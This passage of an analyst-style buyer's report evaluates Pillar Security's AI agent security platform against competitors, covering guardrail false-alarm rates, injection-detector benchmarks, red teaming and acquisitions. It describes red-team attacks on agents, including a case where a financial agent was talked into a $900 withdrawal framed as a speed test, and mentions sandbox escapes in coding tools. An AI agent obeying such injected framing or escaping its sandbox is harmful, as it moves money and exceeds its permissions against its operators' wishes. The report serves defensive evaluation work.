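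Pillar Security also advertises deployment in the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated section of a cloud provider's infrastructure that the customer controls. Prompts and logs could then stay in the customer's account, under its own rules for access, location and deletion. The clear-text copies would still exist, and anyone with access to the logs could read them. The setups in both gateway guides send traffic to Pillar's hosted service, and LiteLLM's integration accepts no other address. A customer who wants a private deployment should therefore ask which gateways support it and what data, if any, still goes to Pillar.

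### Monitoring what an agent does over time

Pillar Security says it tracks the tools an agent calls, the permissions it uses and its decision patterns, and flags departures from the agent's business purpose. At the shop, Pillar might raise an alert if the refund agent began looking up hundreds of customers who had never written in. Sarig adds that Pillar evaluates the whole session, so it can catch an instruction hidden in a retrieved document even when the individual turn looks harmless.

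Pillar's public material doesn't explain how the software determines what is normal for an agent, or how far the agent must stray from it to trigger an alert. TrueFoundry's gateway removes the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, before sending a conversation to Pillar. Pillar would therefore have to get the agent's purpose from another source, perhaps its inventory or Red Graph.

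### How adaptive are the guardrails?

Pillar Security calls its guardrails adaptive because they use Red Graph's findings about the same application and adjust to each agent's purpose. The company says adjusting to the agent's purpose reduces false positives, meaning alerts on harmless content.

The public documents don't explain what a finding changes in the guardrails. It could add a rule, lower a scanner's threshold or retrain a detector, each with different side effects. A narrow rule might stop only the exact attack that Red Graph used, while a lower threshold would catch more variants but also block more legitimate requests. Sarig and Karliner wrote that customers can "automatically harden the system" with the findings, but didn't mention a way to undo a change. Promptfoo, a competing tool, documents a process in which the customer regenerates the guardrail's policies after a scan,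 then reviews missed attacks and false positives.

Customers can attach an application identifier to each request, which would let Pillar keep separate settings for each agent. This is consistent with Pillar's claim, but none of the Pillar settings in the gateway guides controls adaptation. Those settings cover masking, storage and how detailed responses are.

The helpdesk test could have provided evidence, since Pillar ran the same objectives on several releases, but Sarig doesn't say whether Pillar's guardrails were on during any of the runs.

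Pillar's product pages, launch posts and integration guides also give no detection or false-positive rates, before or after tuning. Portkey, another gateway, reported in an undated announcement that Pillar had monitored more than 300,000 conversations to refine its models, but that count is little evidence of their accuracy. Pillar's competitor Lakera claims false-positive rates as low as 0.1–0.2% after tuning to a customer's data. This is Lakera's own best case, but buyers can test it.

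### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

Suppose a company's agents receive a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail that detects 95% of attacks raises 95 correct alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, it raises 9,999 false alerts. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if a share *p* of requests are attacks, the guardrail detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same 100 attacks in a million requests, changing the two rates gives:

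| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 48.7% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, but perfect detection barely changes it. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Pillar. The share would be higher for a public chatbot that people attack all day.

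Each of the 9,999 false alarms wastes analysts' time if the guardrail only logs, or becomes a refused request if it blocks. Agents make this worse because one task involves many checks. An agent that makes five tool calls, one at a time, calls the model six times, which adds up to 22 checks if all four checkpoints are used. At a 1% false-alarm rate per check, about one harmless task in five would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

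### Independent measurements of similar guardrails

False-alarm rates vary widely among other guardrails. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen openly available injection detectors on the data that tools return to agents. The detectors flagged between 0% and over 90% of harmless results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, one detector flagged 30% of harmless results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

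Detection rates varied just as widely. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, the best detector caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of them in a second agent benchmark. Another detector caught 95% in a benchmark that resembled its training data, but only 2% in AgentDojo. Liu used fixed attacks and notes that an attacker who adapted to a detector would get more injections past it.

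Legal contracts are hard for guardrails to screen because they are full of legitimate commands. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven open guardrails on them. The worst flagged 92% of the clean contracts in the authors' own collection, and two flagged every contract in a public one. Other guardrails rarely raised false alarms but missed most attacks, and the authors judged none of the eleven usable. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, flagged no clean contracts and perfectly separated tampered contracts from the originals. The authors work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company.

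*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, found a different balance of errors in three open guardrails across 13 datasets of attacks, harmful content and harmless text. The guardrails wrongly flagged 6–10% of harmless inputs and missed 46–59% of harmful ones. The researchers warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on real traffic.

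*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera's commercial product. It found that the best dedicated guardrails detected harmful content as well as the best general-purpose models, at 93–96%, and that dedicated guardrails were typically about five times faster. For jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and fewer false alarms, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost far more.

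These results are too uneven for a buyer to infer Pillar's accuracy from other products. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs. On TrueFoundry, a customer could do this by running Pillar in Audit mode on a few weeks of ordinary traffic and reviewing what it flags. To measure detection as well, the customer would have to add its own attacks, including some that Red Graph had not found.

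## Comparison with competing products

Several other companies sell some of the same functions. Palo Alto Networks, which offers Prisma AIRS, and Cisco, which offers AI Defense, are both large suppliers of network security. Promptfoo makes a testing tool that can also generate guardrails, and Zenity specialises in controlling AI agents.

The table compares Pillar with Cisco AI Defense, Promptfoo, Prisma AIRS and Zenity. The Cisco column follows the chapters of Cisco's *AI Defense User Guide*, the Promptfoo column follows Promptfoo's documentation, and the other two rely on company posts and news reports. "Not described" means that the function doesn't appear in these sources, though the product may still have it.

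| Function | Pillar | Prisma AIRS | Cisco AI Defense | Promptfoo | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Code, cloud, laptops | Cloud, online software, endpoints | Inventory, AWS and GitHub connections | Customer adds each target | Agents on connected platforms and laptops |
| Posture | Permissions, settings, dependencies | Supply chain, agent behaviour | Model and MCP scanning | Not described | Agent posture management |
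| Red teaming | Multi-step attacks on agents | Multi-step attacks on agents | Standard and adaptive tests | Attacks by risk area | Not described |
| Runtime checks | Prompts, replies, tool calls | Applications and agents | Gateway, API, MCP guardrails | Inputs, outputs, tool calls | Actions, before they happen |
| Governance | Policy rules, audit reports | Central gateway policies | Policy editor, data-loss rules | Not described | Limits on each agent |
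| Deployment | Hosted or customer's cloud | Managed from a cloud console | Hosted or hybrid | API, on-premise possible | Platform integrations |

Noma Security is another competitor. TechIntelPro's *Noma Security Named Gartner Cool Vendor in AI Security* (2025) calls Noma's product a comprehensive platform for securing AI and agents, but this description is too vague for a function-by-function comparison.

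### How Promptfoo turns attacks into guardrails

Promptfoo is the closest match for Pillar's adaptive guardrails, and it explains its process in much more detail. According to Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails*, a customer of its enterprise version goes through these steps:

1. Run test attacks on an application. Promptfoo records the ones that succeed.
2. Generate policies from those attacks. A policy is a written description of what to block, warn about or allow.
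3. Try the policies on sample prompts, edit them and save them.
4. Connect the application, so that it sends its traffic to the guardrail for a verdict.
5. Review missed attacks and false alarms, and regenerate the policies after the next round of attacks.

A language model writes the policies from up to 500 successful attacks per vulnerability and merges overlapping policies. This keeps the list short, but Promptfoo warns that a needed rule can be lost when it is merged into a broader one.

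The guardrail first runs simple pattern checks, such as for card numbers, and then has a language model judge the text against the policies. It returns a severity score from 0 to 1, and the customer sets the scores that trigger a warning or a block. In Promptfoo's example, a prompt with some hate speech scores 0.30, which is too low to trigger either.

Promptfoo's guardrails used to check only what users typed. In its December 2025 documentation, Promptfoo told customers to get output filtering from a cloud provider. The current product checks inputs and outputs by default, and customers can extend it to tool calls and their results.

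However, Promptfoo doesn't generate tool-call policies from attack findings. Suppose a test attack persuades the online shop's agent to refund an order that doesn't qualify. Promptfoo could write a policy against that kind of message, but the shop would have to write its own policy for the refund call. This is a serious gap for agents, because an attacker can easily reword a message but still has to get the agent to call the refund tool.

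Pillar's account covers more than Promptfoo's but gives less detail. In *Pillar Security Named as a 2026 Gartner® Cool Vendor*, Karliner and Sarig (2026) write that a "red-team finding becomes a policy" and that a retest then proves the fix. This suggests that a finding adds a rule rather than lowering a scanner's threshold. They add that findings tune the guardrails on employees' machines and that live traffic shapes the next red-team attacks, neither of which Promptfoo describes.

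Promptfoo's policies change only when someone regenerates them, so customers know who controls the changes. Handwritten policies survive regeneration, and customers can delete a generated policy that causes false alarms, although it may return at the next regeneration. Pillar doesn't document such controls, or whether a new policy can cover tool calls. A buyer could check both in a demonstration by asking Pillar to turn one finding into a policy and then undo it.

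Promptfoo says its adaptive guardrails block only attacks similar to those its tests have found. Pillar's tuning may have the same limit, though its general scanners could catch some unfamiliar attacks. The December 2025 documentation gave a checking time of 200–500 milliseconds and described false positives as "minimal" without giving a figure.

### Other differences that matter to a buyer

Palo Alto Networks offers agent testing much like Pillar's. Its *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack on a financial agent. The testing engine told the agent that a withdrawal was only a speed test, and the agent reported withdrawing $900 and gave a transaction number. The company treats this number as proof that money moved, but a model can make one up, so a log of tool calls would be better evidence.

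Palo Alto Networks' posture checks may be spread across more than one product. Palo Alto Networks (2026) describes Prisma AIRS as assessing the AI supply chain and agents' behaviour before release. Palo Alto Networks' *Implementing AI Security with Cortex Cloud AI-SPM* (2025) covers posture management in the company's cloud security suite, including checks for disabled guardrails and for training data that anyone can change. A buyer should ask which licence includes which checks.

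Cisco's strength is private deployment. Its guide has setup chapters for AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cisco's own AI hardware. Pillar Security also offers deployment in the customer's cloud, but its home page doesn't explain the setup. Cisco's guide covers model scanning and MCP scanning but has no chapter on turning test findings into guardrails.

Zenity concentrates on agents that run on other companies' platforms. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026) lists Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, as well as coding agents and custom agents on the big cloud services. Otto (2026) points out in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that Zenity can enforce its limits only as far as each platform allows. If a platform lets outsiders read an agent's actions but not stop them, Zenity can only raise an alert. Pillar has a similar problem wherever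 the customer hasn't connected it to a gateway or another point of control.

### Claims to be first or unique

Pillar launched Red Graph in December 2025, calling it the "World's First Attack Surface Mapping & Continuous Testing for AI Agents" in the title of a blog post. Continuous testing of agents wasn't new, since Promptfoo's documentation from the same month already listed AI agents among its targets and described a repeating cycle of attacks and guardrail updates. The documentation didn't describe a map of an agent's tools and data, so Pillar may have been the first to sell mapping and continuous testing together. Palo Alto Networks extended its red teaming from AI applications to agents three months later.

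Pillar's home page also calls SAIL the "first process-driven guide to building your AI security roadmap". That claim depends on a narrow reading of "AI security roadmap", because ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard for AI lifecycle processes, is older than SAIL. Pillar published a post about the standard's security implications in January 2024. Balzam and Yakir make the more defensible claim that SAIL is process-oriented, while most standards focus on risk or governance.

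Pillar says in its AWS Marketplace listing that business context sets it apart, meaning that its discovery, testing and guardrails all use the same information about what each agent is for. Its competitors make similar claims. Prisma AIRS queries an agent about its business context before attacking it, Zenity identifies what each agent is supposed to do, and Promptfoo builds its policies from the application's context.

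Like Pillar, Promptfoo and Palo Alto Networks connect attack findings to guardrails. Promptfoo generates guardrail policies from the findings, and Palo Alto Networks recommends specific runtime settings for each one. Pillar could still do this best, but a buyer would need test results to know.

### Who is buying whom

All three startups in the table have agreed to be bought by larger companies. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026), but it is unclear whether the deal has closed. Otto reported that F5, which sells products for managing and protecting application traffic, announced its purchase of Zenity on 3 December 2026. F5 expects to complete the purchase in the second quarter of its 2027 financial year, if regulators approve. Vanta's purchase of Pillar may also still be pending,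 and the purchase price is unclear.

These deals follow a run of similar ones. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy Protect AI in April 2025, and SentinelOne made a deal for Prompt Security that August. A month later, F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, more than four times what the startup had raised (SiliconANGLE, *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M*, 2025). Fortinet followed with a deal for Virtue AI in 2026 (Kerravala, *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, August 2026).

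Palo Alto Networks has also bought Portkey, the gateway company that partnered with Pillar in August 2024. A customer who connects Pillar through Portkey now depends on a competitor's gateway. Palo Alto Networks has an incentive to make its own guardrails the easiest to use there.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, predicted in the interview *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026) that model scanning and most posture management will become features of larger products, and that gateways and model providers will absorb prompt-injection detection. He expects the surviving products to be those that control what an agent may do during use, taking into account whom it is acting for. Much of what Pillar sells falls into the categories he expects to disappear as separate products, though its monitoring of agents' actions is closer to the kind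 he expects to last.

### A specialist or an existing supplier

A company that already buys its security from Palo Alto Networks or Cisco has good reasons to start with that supplier's AI security products. The supplier's software already runs on the company's networks and machines, so it can block an agent there without a new integration. The security team also avoids another contract and console.

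Suites can also be difficult to integrate. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that the research firm Gartner cited integration complexity as a challenge, but says it has brought its AI controls into one console. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* warned that acquired products take time to reach the buyer's platform. It said these integrations should go faster than some others because the startups are small and most of their products were built for the cloud.

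A specialist can concentrate on new kinds of attack and work with whatever cloud, gateway and model the customer uses. Pillar's research is the best public evidence for this advantage. In July 2026 its researchers published seven sandbox escapes that affected coding tools including Codex, Cursor and Antigravity. This work shows that they are skilled at finding flaws, but not that Pillar's product catches them. Pillar's small size is a disadvantage in research. Zenity's lab alone has more than 30 threat researchers, while Pillar had about 20 employees in total when Refresh Miami reported on it.

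Vanta's purchase of Pillar weakens the argument for choosing Pillar as an independent supplier. Vanta has more than 20,000 customers, according to Fairfield, and could give Pillar much more money and reach. But AI traffic doesn't usually pass through Vanta's compliance software, so Vanta may not give Pillar new places to block attacks, whereas F5 offers them to Zenity. Before signing a long contract, a buyer should ask Vanta whether Pillar will remain available separately and which gateways it will keep supporting.

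Customers use Promptfoo to test applications built on models from many companies, including OpenAI's competitors. After OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, some will want assurance that the product will keep treating all those models equally.

### The partnership with Wiz

Companies can also combine Pillar with Wiz, a larger supplier whose software maps a customer's cloud systems and their weaknesses. *From AI Discovery to Attack Surface Mapping* (Sarig, 2026) announces an integration in which Wiz finds AI systems in the cloud and identifies the ones exposed to attack. Pillar's Red Graph then attacks those systems on a schedule, looking for prompt injection, leaks of standing instructions and ways to extract data through tools. The results, with recordings of the attacks, go back into Wiz's map.

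A security team can then see in one place that an agent is reachable from the internet, that it has access to customer data and that an attack on it succeeded. The integration covers only discovery and red teaming, so customers must configure Pillar's guardrails and governance separately.

Sarig's promise of a complete inventory with "no blind spots" is too strong. Wiz's part of the integration covers the cloud, so the inventory would miss a coding agent on an employee's laptop unless the customer also used Pillar's endpoint product. The two companies' products also overlap enough that a Wiz customer may need only Red Graph from Pillar, but Pillar's AWS listing offers only the whole platform.

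### The list price

That listing gives a price of $175,000 per unit for 12 months but doesn't define a unit. Securing ten AI applications would cost $175,000 a year if one unit covers a whole organisation, or $1.75 million if it covers one application. AWS infrastructure charges may be extra. A buyer should get the definition in writing, along with the price of adding agents midway through the contract, because discovery may find far more agents than expected.

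### Awards, testimonials and independent tests

Pillar's most prominent award is its inclusion in a July 2026 Gartner report on innovations in AI software security. According to Karliner and Sarig, Gartner highlighted Red Graph, the runtime guardrails and SAIL. Their post mentions no hands-on test, and Gartner states in its disclaimer that its research is opinion and not an endorsement.

Gartner has also recognized Pillar's competitors. Prompt Security and Noma appeared in its 2025 report on cool vendors in AI security. In 2026, Gartner named Palo Alto Networks the "Company to Beat" in AI security platforms and Zenity the one to beat in AI agent governance. It chose Palo Alto Networks for its acquisitions, large customer base and successful integration, which reflect market position more than how many attacks Prisma AIRS stops.

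Frost & Sullivan, another research firm, named Pillar its 2025 "Competitive Strategy Leader" for AI security, an award for business strategy, as its title suggests. Latio, a smaller analyst firm, called Pillar a technical innovator in its 2026 market report, which sounds closer to a judgement of the product. Latio has a connection to Pillar, which credits Latio's founder, James Berthoty, as a contributor to both versions of SAIL, but this doesn't make Latio's opinion wrong.

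The people quoted in testimonials on Pillar's home page have similar ties. Tomer Maman of Similarweb and Sean Wright of AvidXchange both contributed to SAIL. The third is Rotem Weiss, whose company, Tavily, announced a partnership with Pillar in February 2025. Wright praises Pillar for protecting financial data without sacrificing speed, but gives no measurements of protection or speed.

No public, independent head-to-head test appears to include Pillar. Pillar has published several comparisons of its own, all by Sarig, including October 2026 guides to 12 agent security vendors and 11 runtime security platforms. These can help a buyer list candidates, but Pillar is a poor judge of which product is best because it sells one of them. A fairer comparison would test each product on an identical copy of one of the buyer's agents, with the same hidden flaws and the same week of ordinary traffic,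 and count how many flaws it catches and how much ordinary traffic it wrongly blocks.
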